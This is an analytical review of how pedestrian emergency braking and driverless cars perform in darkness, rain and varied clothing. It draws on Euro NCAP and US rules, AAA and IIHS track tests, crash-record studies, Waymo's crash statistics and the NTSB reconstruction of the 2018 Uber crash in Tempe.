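Under Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026), carmakers should supply at least three clips of 3 to 5 seconds for each type of road user, showing the system recognising that road user in bad weather. They also describe how they validated the system and how far they drove, and the form has spaces for detection and false-braking rates. They can leave out figures that are unavailable or commercially sensitive. Performance is allowed to drop in bad weather if the function remains at least partly available and the carmaker gives a technical explanation.

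Three clips show that the system can recognise a pedestrian in the rain, but not how often it fails. A carmaker could find three good clips even if its system missed half the pedestrians it encountered. The detection rates would be more useful, but Euro NCAP wants to know whether each carmaker has made a reasonable effort to validate its system, and does not use the rates to compare carmakers.

The weather layer also has little effect on the rating. The pedestrian tests are worth 10 points, and 1 of these is for robustness. Carmakers earn an equal share of that point for each layer they claim, and bad weather is one of 7 to 10 layers, depending on the situation. Bad weather is worth about 0.11 points, or 1 percent of the pedestrian score, so a car whose PAEB stopped working in fog could still earn nearly all the points.

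The weather layer covers only whether the system detects and recognises people, so a wet road's effect on braking does not count. The form covers what share of the validation driving was on wet roads, but not how well the car stopped there.

Suppose a car brakes at the limit of its tyres and stops just short of the dummy. If it started braking at the same point on a wet road, it would hit the dummy at

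impact speed = test speed × √(1 − wet friction / track friction)

The delay before braking does not affect the calculation because it is the same on both surfaces. If a car travelling at 50 km/h only just stops before the dummy on a track with a friction coefficient of 0.9, it would hit the dummy at 33 km/h on a bad wet road with a coefficient of 0.5, and at 20 km/h on a better wet road with a coefficient of 0.75. A car that stopped well short of the dummy on the track would hit it more slowly or not at all.

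### The US standard and its deadline

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, the US braking rule, sets a legal minimum, not a rating. In one test, the car approaches at 10 to 60 km/h and must avoid an adult dummy crossing from the right at 5 km/h, in daylight and in the dark, with low and high beams. The car must also avoid an adult dummy standing in its path when driving at up to 55 km/h, and one walking ahead of it when driving at up to 65 km/h, in daylight and in the dark.

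Two other tests take place only in daylight. In one, a child comes out from behind parked cars, and in the other, an adult runs across from the left. The road is dry, as in Europe. At night, the American crossing test is harder for a camera than the European one because it has no street lighting.

*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) cites NHTSA's estimate that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. These figures include crashes between vehicles as well as crashes with pedestrians. The carmakers' Alliance challenged the standard in court in January 2025. The court paused the case the next month while the government reviewed the standard, and the case was still paused in April 2026.

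The two-year delay to the automatic emergency braking rule, which NHTSA announced in November 2026, is only a proposal, so the original deadline still stands. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, as saying the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (Chase, 2026), the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary, and confusing at a time when the government is speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars, which also use automatic braking.

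### Four cars at night

In 2019, AAA drove four popular car models toward a pedestrian dummy on an unlit track at 40 km/h with low beams on. None of them warned the driver or braked in any of the 16 runs. In 2025, AAA repeated the test with newer versions of the same models, and they avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs.

| Car | Avoided the dummy in 2019 | Avoided the dummy in 2025 | Avoided it in 2025, high-visibility clothing |
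|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

In daylight, the four cars avoided the dummy in 18 of 20 runs. At night, only the Camry avoided it in all its runs, which the US standard will require at speeds up to 60 km/h.

The Accord and the Malibu offered about the same protection, even though the Accord hit the dummy less often. The Accord avoided the dummy twice, slowed to 18 km/h before one impact and did not brake in the other two runs. The Malibu avoided it once, slowed to 11, 21 and 35 km/h before three impacts and did not brake before the fourth. According to Monfort and Mueller's curve, an average pedestrian's risk of serious injury would be 14 percent across the Accord's five runs and 13 percent across the Malibu's, compared with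 33 percent without any braking.

The Tesla's results depended partly on the test driver, who released the accelerator within half a second of each warning but did not brake. This slows an electric car because the motor recharges the battery. In the five daytime runs with ordinary clothing, the Tesla warned the driver but never applied its emergency brakes. AAA counted three of these runs as avoided collisions. But the car slowed at no more than 0.2 g, so it needed over 30 metres to stop, and the warnings came at 24 to 27 metres. The car must still have been moving when the dummy got out of its way, with 14 to 22 centimetres to spare. In the other two runs, it hit the dummy at 26 km/h.

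AAA's procedure measures what happens when the driver reacts a little. It does not show whether the emergency brakes would come on in time if a distracted driver kept a foot on the accelerator.

Another track test suggests that the camera is the weak point at night. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues fitted a car with one camera and one radar of the kind that carmakers use, and drove it towards dummy vehicles (*Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*). In the dark, the camera detected far fewer of them and measured their distance and speed less accurately, while the radar was hardly affected. They did not test pedestrians. Because people return a weaker radar echo than cars, the radar would probably compensate less for the camera if a person were ahead.

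### Clothing and street lighting

In *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reports its tests of three 2023 car models. At night, each car drove at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road. The researchers changed the dummy's clothes and set the lighting at the crossing to 0, 10 or 20 lux. The federal government recommends 20 lux for crossings.

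A Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84 percent of runs, and a Mazda CX-5 hit it in 88 percent. A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one run, in which the car slowed by 82 percent. The table shows how much the Honda and the Mazda slowed on average with low beams.

| Dummy's clothing | Honda, unlit | Honda, 20 lux | Mazda, unlit | Mazda, 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 39% | 30% | 84% |
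| White | 0% | 62% | 38% | 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 53% | 62% |
| Reflective strips on limbs and joints | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Reflective strips help human drivers recognise a person by the movement of the arms and legs, but neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all when the dummy wore them. IIHS does not know why. The strips may be so bright in the headlamps that the camera records a few separate bright lines instead of the outline of a person.

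When the dummy wore white, the Honda's average speed reduction fell from 95 percent at 10 lux to 62 percent in the brighter 20 lux test. On the unlit road with the dummy in black, the Honda did not slow at all with low beams but slowed by 40 percent with high beams.

The hit rates of 84 and 88 percent depend on the mix of clothing and lighting IIHS chose. Few pedestrians wear reflective strips, so these rates do not show how often the cars would hit people on an ordinary night. The comparison between the cars is more useful, since all three faced the same conditions. The Forester shows that production cars can already brake for pedestrians in reflective clothing. The poor results of the other two are consistent with an earlier IIHS finding that PAEB reduces pedestrian crashes by 27 percent overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads.

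AAA's high-visibility outfit was a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, like those American road workers wear. The outfit made little difference across the four cars, which avoided hitting the dummy in 13 of 20 night runs with it and 12 of 20 without it. But the Honda Accord, which had responded to the ordinary dummy in three of five runs, did not respond to the high-visibility one in any of five. If clothing made no difference, a split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in six. The result is more convincing alongside the IIHS tests, in which another Honda failed to slow for a reflective jacket at any light level.

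### Separating water on the sensor from water on the road

In real rain, a car detects pedestrians later and needs more distance to brake, so testers cannot tell from a collision alone which effect caused it. They can separate the two effects with four sets of runs: one on a dry road in clear air, one on a wet road in clear air, one on a dry road with spray in front of the sensors, and one on a wet road with spray.

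In this invented example, a car travelling at 40 km/h normally starts to brake 9 metres from the dummy. Rain on the sensors delays braking until the car is 6 metres away. The friction coefficient is 0.9 on the dry track and 0.5 on the wet one.

| | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | stops 2 m short | hits at 21 km/h |
| Rain on the sensors | hits at 15 km/h | hits at 29 km/h |

Here the wet road does more harm than the delay, so better tyres or earlier braking would help more than a clearer camera image. With a different car, the delay might do more harm. Standard track instruments already record the distances needed to distinguish the two problems. If braking starts closer to the dummy than in dry conditions, the cause is the sensors or software. If the car needs more distance to stop once braking has started, the cause is the road surface, the tyres or gentler braking.

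Testers can easily wet an outdoor track, but producing the same rain or fog in every run is much harder because wind moves it. A weather hall is a closed building where nozzles produce rain or fog of a chosen strength and testers can also control the lighting. They can compare cars in nearly the same fog, or gradually thicken it until the system no longer detects the pedestrian dummy.

The main limitation of weather halls is their length. Euro NCAP's straight-line tests normally start 4 seconds before impact, when a car at 50 km/h is 56 metres from the dummy. Accelerating to that speed at 3 m/s² takes about another 32 metres, so the hall would have to be nearly 90 metres long. At 25 km/h, 36 metres would be enough. A short hall can test sensors on a stationary car, or a complete car at low speed, but it cannot test stopping from normal town speeds.

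Spray also wets the hall floor, so testers have to drain or cover the floor to measure only the effect on the sensors. The rain may be as uneven as the spray that Xia and colleagues measured, so testers need to measure rainfall along the car's path rather than rely on the nozzle setting.

Hall tests also leave out some effects of rain on a real road. The car drives slowly and with no other traffic, so little spray reaches the windscreen and the wipers have less water to clear. A car that detects the dummy at 25 km/h in a hall may still miss a pedestrian when following a lorry at 50 km/h in the rain.

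### Why a small change can turn a pass into a failure

While developing the new scheme, Euro NCAP's laboratories tested four cars with small variations on the standard test. Palao and colleagues report that some systems scored well in the standard test but much worse when the testers put traffic cones along the car's path, parked a car nearby or partly hid the pedestrian. Changes to the dummy's speed, direction or starting position caused large drops in score more often than changes to its appearance or surroundings.

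Even a successful stop leaves little room for error. In AAA's 12 successful night runs with a dummy in ordinary clothing, the cars came within 0.3 to 2.1 metres of it. At 40 km/h, a car covers 2.1 metres in 0.19 seconds, so a slightly later detection could have led to a collision in any of these runs. The cars could have braked only slightly harder to compensate, because their braking already peaked at 0.8 to 1.05 g, which is close to the limit of their tyres.

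Clutter, which an empty track lacks, can cause such a delay even if the system eventually detects the pedestrian. A camera may merge a pedestrian and a nearby post into one shape, and a radar may merge the echoes from a pedestrian and a parked SUV. Engineers may also make the system wait for more evidence near parked cars because parked cars often cause false braking, as they did in Hiratsuka and colleagues' early tests.

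Carmakers also know the standard test in advance, including the dummy's size, speed and starting point. They have a strong incentive to adjust the system until it passes, since a good rating helps to sell cars. This can distort the results even if no one cheats. If engineers repeatedly test a system with the same dummy on an empty track and keep the settings that work best, the system will be better suited to that situation than to others.

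A car's rating may be a poor guide to its performance in other conditions. IIHS had earlier rated the Honda CR-V's night-time pedestrian braking "advanced", using dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. In the clothing study, the CR-V did not slow for dummies in reflective clothing at any light level. The clothing tests do not show whether it failed because it was tuned to the rating test or because its camera has a general weakness.

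Random checks make narrow tuning harder, because the carmaker does not know which cells or layers Euro NCAP will choose. But the carmaker does know the full list, so a system could handle the listed bins, bollards and poles and still fail with a pram or a hedge. Palao and colleagues say Euro NCAP plans to test wider ranges of conditions from 2029 and may add changes in weather and lighting, probably with more simulation and tests on real roads.

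### What a few runs with a dummy can show

Five runs can show that a car sometimes fails, but they are too few to show that it is reliable. The Camry's five successes in the dark are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 successful runs, which is hardly practical for every combination of speed, clothing and light.

Pooling the runs of different cars does not solve the problem. AAA's overall success rate of 60 percent applies only to the four models it tested, which ranged from one success in five runs to five in five. AAA chose these models because it had tested earlier versions in 2019, so they are not a representative sample of cars on the road.

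AAA and IIHS both tested at a single speed of 40 km/h, which is a reasonable choice. In 471 German crashes studied by Petersson and colleagues, cars averaged 37 km/h two seconds before impact if the pedestrian came from the right, and 44 km/h if from the left. But speeds varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 15 km/h. With a half-second delay, a car on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8 needs 13 metres to stop from 40 km/h and 26 metres from 60 km/h. At night, a camera that detects a pedestrian in a dark coat in time at 40 km/h may not detect one from twice as far away, as it would need to at 60 km/h.

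A dummy makes tests safe and repeatable, but it is only a rough substitute for a person. It crosses at a steady speed on its platform and never glances at the car, hesitates or turns back. Perez and colleagues point out that carmakers train their systems to recognise real people, so a system may not recognise a dummy with unusual clothes as a person. A car that fails the test might therefore still detect a real pedestrian. A carmaker could also include the standard dummy in its training images, and the system would then detect it more reliably than a real pedestrian.

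Testers could check this by parking the car and recording the dummy and volunteers in the same clothes, at the same distances and in the same light. If the system detected both equally often, testers could trust the braking tests more. The comparison would be most useful for reflective clothing, because it could show whether the Honda and the Mazda would also fail to recognise a real road worker.

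## Crash records of braking systems and driverless cars

Crash records cover real pedestrians instead of dummies, but they do not show how often a car met a pedestrian without harm, because police write a report only when something goes wrong. Researchers must therefore estimate how many crashes would have happened without the system they are studying. They do this by comparing cars with and without PAEB, or by comparing an ADS's crashes per mile with those of human drivers.

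### The same models with and without PAEB

The best-known US estimate of how pedestrian automatic emergency braking (PAEB) affects pedestrian crash risk comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) used nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes of cars from model years 2017 to 2020. PAEB was optional on these models, so Cicchino could compare otherwise identical cars with and without it.

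One method counted pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle per year. The other, quasi-induced exposure, needs no record of how far the cars drove. It uses a type of crash that PAEB cannot affect to estimate how much each group of cars was on the road:

effect = 1 − (P₁ / C₁) / (P₀ / C₀)

*P* is the number of pedestrian crashes and *C* is the number of crashes that PAEB does not affect, for cars with PAEB (1) and without it (0). The two methods gave reductions of 25 to 27 percent in all pedestrian crashes and 29 to 30 percent in those with injuries.

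For about 650 crashes, Cicchino also knew the lighting, the speed limit and whether the car was turning. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) gives the results:

| Situation | Change in pedestrian crashes with PAEB |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% fewer |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with street lights | 33% fewer |
| Night, no street lights | no difference |
| Speed limit up to 40 km/h | 32% fewer |
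| Speed limit 48 to 56 km/h | 34% fewer |
| Speed limit 80 km/h or more | no difference |
| Car turning | no difference |

Each row includes so few crashes that PAEB could still have a small benefit where the result is "no difference". But more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022). If PAEB prevented none of the deaths in those crashes and a third of all other pedestrian deaths, it would prevent little more than a fifth of the total.

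### Larger studies with newer cars

A much larger study by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, found a smaller effect. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) used police reports from 16 states and found that cars with PAEB had 9 percent fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3 to 14 percent.

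The raw numbers show how much such estimates depend on statistical adjustment. PARTS used cars struck from behind as its unaffected crashes:

| | Hit a pedestrian or cyclist | Struck from behind | Ratio per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With PAEB | 4,168 | 290,485 | 14.3 |
| Without PAEB | 12,883 | 660,072 | 19.5 |

The formula gives a 26 percent reduction, close to the IIHS result. But cars with PAEB are newer on average, and newer cars tend to crash less for other reasons. When PARTS adjusted for model year, driver, road and conditions, the estimated reduction fell to 9 percent.

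That does not prove that the IIHS figure is too high, because Cicchino compared versions of the same model and adjusted for driver age, driver sex and headlight quality. PARTS also included cyclists and scooter riders, whom some PAEB systems cannot detect. Neither study's data showed whether the driver had switched PAEB off.

A follow-up, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), estimated a 10 percent reduction in fatal or serious crashes, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.8 percent. PAEB seemed to work better in cars from 2020 to 2023 than in older ones, but the difference could be due to chance. Many of the cars in these crash studies are older than those that did better in AAA's night-time track tests in 2025.

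US pedestrian deaths fell by nearly 11 percent in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). Pedestrian automatic emergency braking (PAEB) can explain only a small part of this drop. If another 5 percent of the cars on the road gained PAEB in a year, and it cut the pedestrian deaths involving those cars by 10 percent, total pedestrian deaths would fall by about half a percent.

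### PAEB in rain and darkness

The only study here with a separate result for pedestrians in bad weather comes from Sweden. Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall (2025, *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash*) compared cars from model years 2012 to 2022, again using cars struck from behind as the baseline because the braking system doesn't affect those crashes. Overall, cars with PAEB hit about 20 percent fewer pedestrians than cars without it.

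| Conditions | Pedestrians hit by cars with PAEB | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 271 | 20% | 8 to 32% |
| Darkness | 166 | 17% | −1 to 35% |
| Good visibility | 331 | 17% | 6 to 29% |
| Rain, fog or snow | 64 | 34% | 13 to 55% |

It would be surprising if PAEB really worked twice as well in rain, fog and snow. Even if the weather made no difference, a gap this wide would occur by chance about one time in five.

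The method may also exaggerate PAEB's benefit on wet roads. A car that brakes suddenly is more likely to be hit from behind, as happened in Hiratsuka and colleagues' simulations. If cars with emergency braking were struck from behind 10 percent more often, the formula would show a 9 percent fall in pedestrian crashes even if PAEB did nothing. The error could be larger on wet roads because the following driver needs more room to stop.

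The Swedish estimates come from raw counts, without the adjustments that cut the PARTS figure from 26 to 9 percent, so they could include some of the general advantage of newer cars.

PARTS found no differences in the benefit of pedestrian automatic emergency braking (PAEB) by weather, road surface or light, but it had too few crashes to detect any but large differences. If a tenth of its crashes happened on wet roads, there would be about 420 wet-road crashes with PAEB and 1,290 without. If the measured effect in those crashes were 9 percent, its interval would run from about −2 to 19 percent, so the study could not distinguish a system with no effect from one twice as effective as average. For emergency braking behind another vehicle, where PARTS had far more crashes, the benefit was smaller in bad weather and on poor road surfaces.

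The Swedish result for darkness is compatible with the IIHS finding because it combines lit and unlit roads. An earlier Swedish study, *Effects on crash risk of automatic emergency braking systems* (Kullgren and Amin), found no reduction in darkness. USDOT, the US transport department, puts that study's overall reduction for pedestrians at 8 percent.

Amin and colleagues also compared the injuries of 713 pedestrians who went to hospital. Those hit by cars with PAEB were hurt just as badly as those hit by cars without it. This suggests that PAEB usually either prevents a collision or doesn't brake at all. It may instead reduce some impact speeds but also prevent many of the milder collisions, so that a larger share of those that remain are severe.

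### Seven crashes in 271 million miles

The crash record of Waymo's driverless taxis has to be compared with that of human drivers, because there is no version of the taxis without the software. By the end of June 2026, the taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 7 pedestrian crashes with injuries over that distance, and estimates that human drivers would have had 93.

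| | Crashes | Per million miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 7 | 0.026 | 39 million |
| Human drivers, estimated | 93 | 0.34 | 2.9 million |

That is a reduction of 92 percent, or 93 percent before rounding the number of expected crashes. A count of seven could easily have been four or eleven by luck, and the Poisson distribution shows how far luck could have changed it. If a fleet averages *λ* crashes over a given distance, the probability of exactly *k* is

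P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

The exact 95 percent interval for *λ* is 2.8 to 14.4. A fleet would have seven or more crashes only 2.5 percent of the time if *λ* were 2.8, and seven or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time if *λ* were 14.4. Dividing these limits by the distance gives 0.010 to 0.053 crashes per million miles, which is 84 to 97 percent below the human estimate.

Luck alone therefore cannot explain the gap. The calculation treats the 93 as exact, however, and that number depends on several choices.

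### Where the figure of 93 comes from

Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then makes two adjustments.

The first correction is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes, whereas Waymo must report to NHTSA every crash with an alleged injury. Dividing the police figure by 0.68 corrects for this and raises the figure by 47 percent. Without the correction, the estimate for human drivers would be about 63 crashes instead of 93, and Waymo's reduction would be 89 percent, with an interval of 77 to 96 percent. The 32 percent is a national figure for all injury crashes, so the share for pedestrian crashes in these cities may differ.

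The second adjustment is for location. Suppose human drivers have 3 crashes per million miles in a city centre and 1 in the suburbs, and do 20 percent of their driving in the centre. Their average is 1.4. If a driverless fleet does 60 percent of its driving in the centre, the fair comparison is 2.2, the rate human drivers would have if they drove in the same places. Waymo makes this calculation for small areas of each city.

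Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, calculated human crash rates without either adjustment. Comparing the two sets of figures for injury crashes of all kinds shows what each adjustment does:

| Area | IIHS rate per million miles | IIHS rate divided by 0.68 | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
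| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes accounts for almost the whole difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times as high after that correction, probably mainly because IIHS used the whole built-up area around the city, including its suburbs.

The choice of benchmark matters even more for pedestrian crashes. The IIHS rate for human drivers is 0.084 pedestrian crashes per million miles, a quarter of the rate in Waymo's benchmark. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about 23 pedestrian crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo had seven, which is 69 percent fewer, with an interval of 37 to 88 percent. Waymo has the lower rate even though this comparison is biased against it, because it ignores unreported human crashes and treats suburban miles like miles in central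 San Francisco.

### Darkness, rain and suspended service

Waymo does not adjust its benchmark for the time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night. If driverless taxis do a larger share of their driving at night than other cars do, the benchmark is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it appears. Teoh and colleagues found that 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent for human drivers. But without knowing how many miles each group drove in the dark, nobody can tell whether the difference comes from more night driving or a higher risk at night.

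Both sets of crashes come from the same places, which accounts for weather only indirectly. These places get little snow, so the record can't be used to judge driving in it. The record also contains little evidence about rain. In the IIHS data, which run to the end of 2024, only 2 of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on a wet road.

A driverless service can also stop running in a severe storm while many people keep driving. The human drivers' crashes in the storm remain in the benchmark, which makes the driverless fleet look better. Waymo's published method does not correct separately for this.

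Suspending service in bad weather probably has little effect on the total. Suppose 3 percent of human driving takes place in weather that would stop the service, and the risk of hitting a pedestrian is three times as high in that weather. Removing those miles would lower the human estimate from 93 crashes to 88, and Waymo's reduction would still be 92 percent. Even if the share were 10 percent, the reduction would be 91 percent. Suspensions therefore cannot account for Waymo's good record, but because of them the record does not show how safely the cars would drive in a storm.

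### Can a company assess its own cars?

Waymo produced this comparison itself, as it did its simulated crashes. But it publishes its mileage by location and a list of the crashes it counted, which researchers can match to the reports it must file with NHTSA. Others can therefore repeat the calculation with different assumptions.

An earlier, peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles and found a statistically significant reduction in pedestrian crashes with injuries. Peer reviewers can check whether a method is sound, but they do not normally audit a company's mileage.

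The IIHS study is a more independent test, although it also relies on Waymo's mileage. Teoh and colleagues accounted for unreported crashes by removing Waymo crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported, rather than by raising the figure for human drivers. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and judged that 159, or 22 percent, were serious enough that a reasonable person might have called the police.

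By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers. They also had 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries per mile. Both results are strong evidence that the cars crash less often overall.

The evidence on pedestrians is much weaker. Waymo had one pedestrian crash, compared with about 4.2 expected at the human rate. A fleet no better than human drivers would have one or none about 8 percent of the time. The interval for Waymo's rate runs from 3 to 169 percent of the human rate. The IIHS study therefore supports Waymo's general claim, but the evidence on pedestrians comes mainly from Waymo's own, longer record.

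### New cars against an average fleet

Waymo's cars are fairly new, while the human benchmark includes impaired or distracted drivers and old cars without PAEB. Waymo replies that the comparison is meant to show how its service changes safety on today's roads, and that the average driver is the right benchmark for that purpose.

The age of the cars seems to explain little of the gap. Waymo cites a study, carried out with the reinsurance company Swiss Re, of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90 percent fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. IIHS estimates that PAEB reduces pedestrian crashes by 27 percent. If every car in the benchmark gained PAEB and crashes fell by that much, the 93 pedestrian crashes would drop to 68, still nearly ten times Waymo's count.

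Comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers is harder because nobody records how many miles those drivers travel. But even if impaired or distracted drivers caused half of the 93 crashes, the remaining crashes would be more than six times Waymo's seven. Teoh and colleagues point out that a car that crashes less often than people do is not necessarily "safe".

Driverless taxis often travel empty, and nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had no occupants. This lowers Waymo's overall injury rate, because there is nobody inside to be hurt, but it doesn't lower the pedestrian injury rate.

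### What seven crashes cannot show

Seven crashes are enough to compare Waymo with human drivers overall, but too few to compare cities, software versions or conditions. If three of the seven happened at night, the exact 95% confidence interval for that count would be 0.6 to 8.8, with the upper limit about 14 times the lower.

Waymo's performance in rain is even harder to judge. About 5 percent of the crashes involving human drivers in the IIHS data happened on wet roads. If the same is true of pedestrian crashes, about 4.6 of the 93 expected crashes would be in the wet. Even if Waymo had only one, the difference could be due to chance, because a fleet no better than human drivers would have one or none about 6 percent of the time. NHTSA's crash reports record the light and road surface, but researchers cannot calculate crash rates from them without knowing how far the cars drove in the same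 conditions.

The count also includes injuries of any severity, so a collision like the one in Santa Monica, in which a Waymo car hit a child, causing minor injuries, counts as much as one that leaves someone disabled. For all road users together, Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, about 3 instead of 58, but it gives no separate figure for pedestrians.

Pedestrian deaths are too rare to show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do. At the 2019 US average of 1.2 pedestrian deaths per billion kilometres, human drivers would kill about 0.5 pedestrians in 271.3 million miles, Waymo's total. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have about a 60 percent chance of killing no pedestrians over that distance. Waymo would have to drive roughly 1.6 billion miles without a pedestrian death, nearly six times its total,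 to show at the usual level of confidence that its rate was below that average. The distance would be shorter if human drivers kill more pedestrians per mile on the city streets where Waymo operates, as seems likely. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes.

### Other driverless operators

Companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, but no national rule requires them to report mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and other companies do not. For them, the public data give only counts:

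| Company, July 2021 to December 2024 | Crashes studied | Possibly serious enough to report to police | Of these, with no human driver in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 488 | 89 | 64 |
| Cruise | 141 | 50 | 41 |
| Zoox | 53 | 10 | 0 |
| Others | 54 | 10 | 0 |

Two of Cruise's 41 driverless crashes involved a pedestrian, compared with one of Waymo's 64. Cruise may have been more dangerous to pedestrians, but these counts do not show that it was, because Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023 and 78 percent of its crashes were in San Francisco, compared with 39 percent of Waymo's. The zeros for Zoox and the others are not evidence of safety, since the table does not show whether they drove any significant distance without a human in the car.

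Companies can also black out parts of the descriptions in their crash reports. A single crash can produce several reports, so Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting, which brings the reports closer to police records but makes crash counts before and after that date hard to compare.

Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its mileage by month and location, with driverless and supervised driving listed separately. Researchers could then calculate a pedestrian crash rate for each company. They would also need mileage by weather and light to learn whether the risk rises in rain or darkness. The cars' sensors and clocks could record those conditions.

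## Pedestrian collisions that investigators examined

Investigators work out why a car hit someone by reconstructing the collision from the car's data, such as what the software detected, where it predicted each person would go and when it commanded the brakes. In the United States, two federal agencies do most of this work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for causes without assigning blame, and NHTSA looks for defects and can seek a recall.

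### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian pushing a bicycle

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental ADS killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lights. A human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence:

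| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | switches between vehicle and unknown object | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
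| 2.6 | 72 km/h | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | bicycle | fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | bicycle | fully in the car's path |

The radar first detected the woman when she was 107 metres away. At 72 km/h, a car with a half-second delay needs 1.8 seconds of warning to stop on a dry road, and this car had 5.6 seconds. Late detection by the sensors therefore did not cause the collision.

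The fault was in how the software used its classifications to predict movement. It combined an object's past positions with a typical goal for that type of object, such as continuing along a lane for a vehicle or bicycle. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions, so it kept treating the woman as a new object and never built up a record of her walking towards the car's lane.

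Darkness may have made the pedestrian harder to classify, because she becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about 2 seconds before impact. When police repeated the approach at 8 km/h under the same lighting, however, the officer driving saw a colleague in similar dark clothes from 194 metres away. The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention darkness.

### Why the Uber car did not brake hard

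The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake for the next second. Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During the pause, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over. After it, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely. Hard braking could no longer do that, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown.

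The operator's phone had been streaming a television show, and she looked up about a second before impact. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h, and braked 0.7 seconds after. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

Removing the pause alone would have helped only a little, because the software also limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by at most 5 m/s² each second, so the car took 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. The table gives estimated outcomes if the car had responded 1.2 seconds before impact, using Monfort and Mueller's injury curve for an average pedestrian and vehicle.

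| Response | Impact speed | Risk of serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 63 km/h | 80% |
| No pause, but Uber's limit on how fast braking builds up | 56 km/h | 67% |
| Braking at 7 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay | 39 km/h | 30% |

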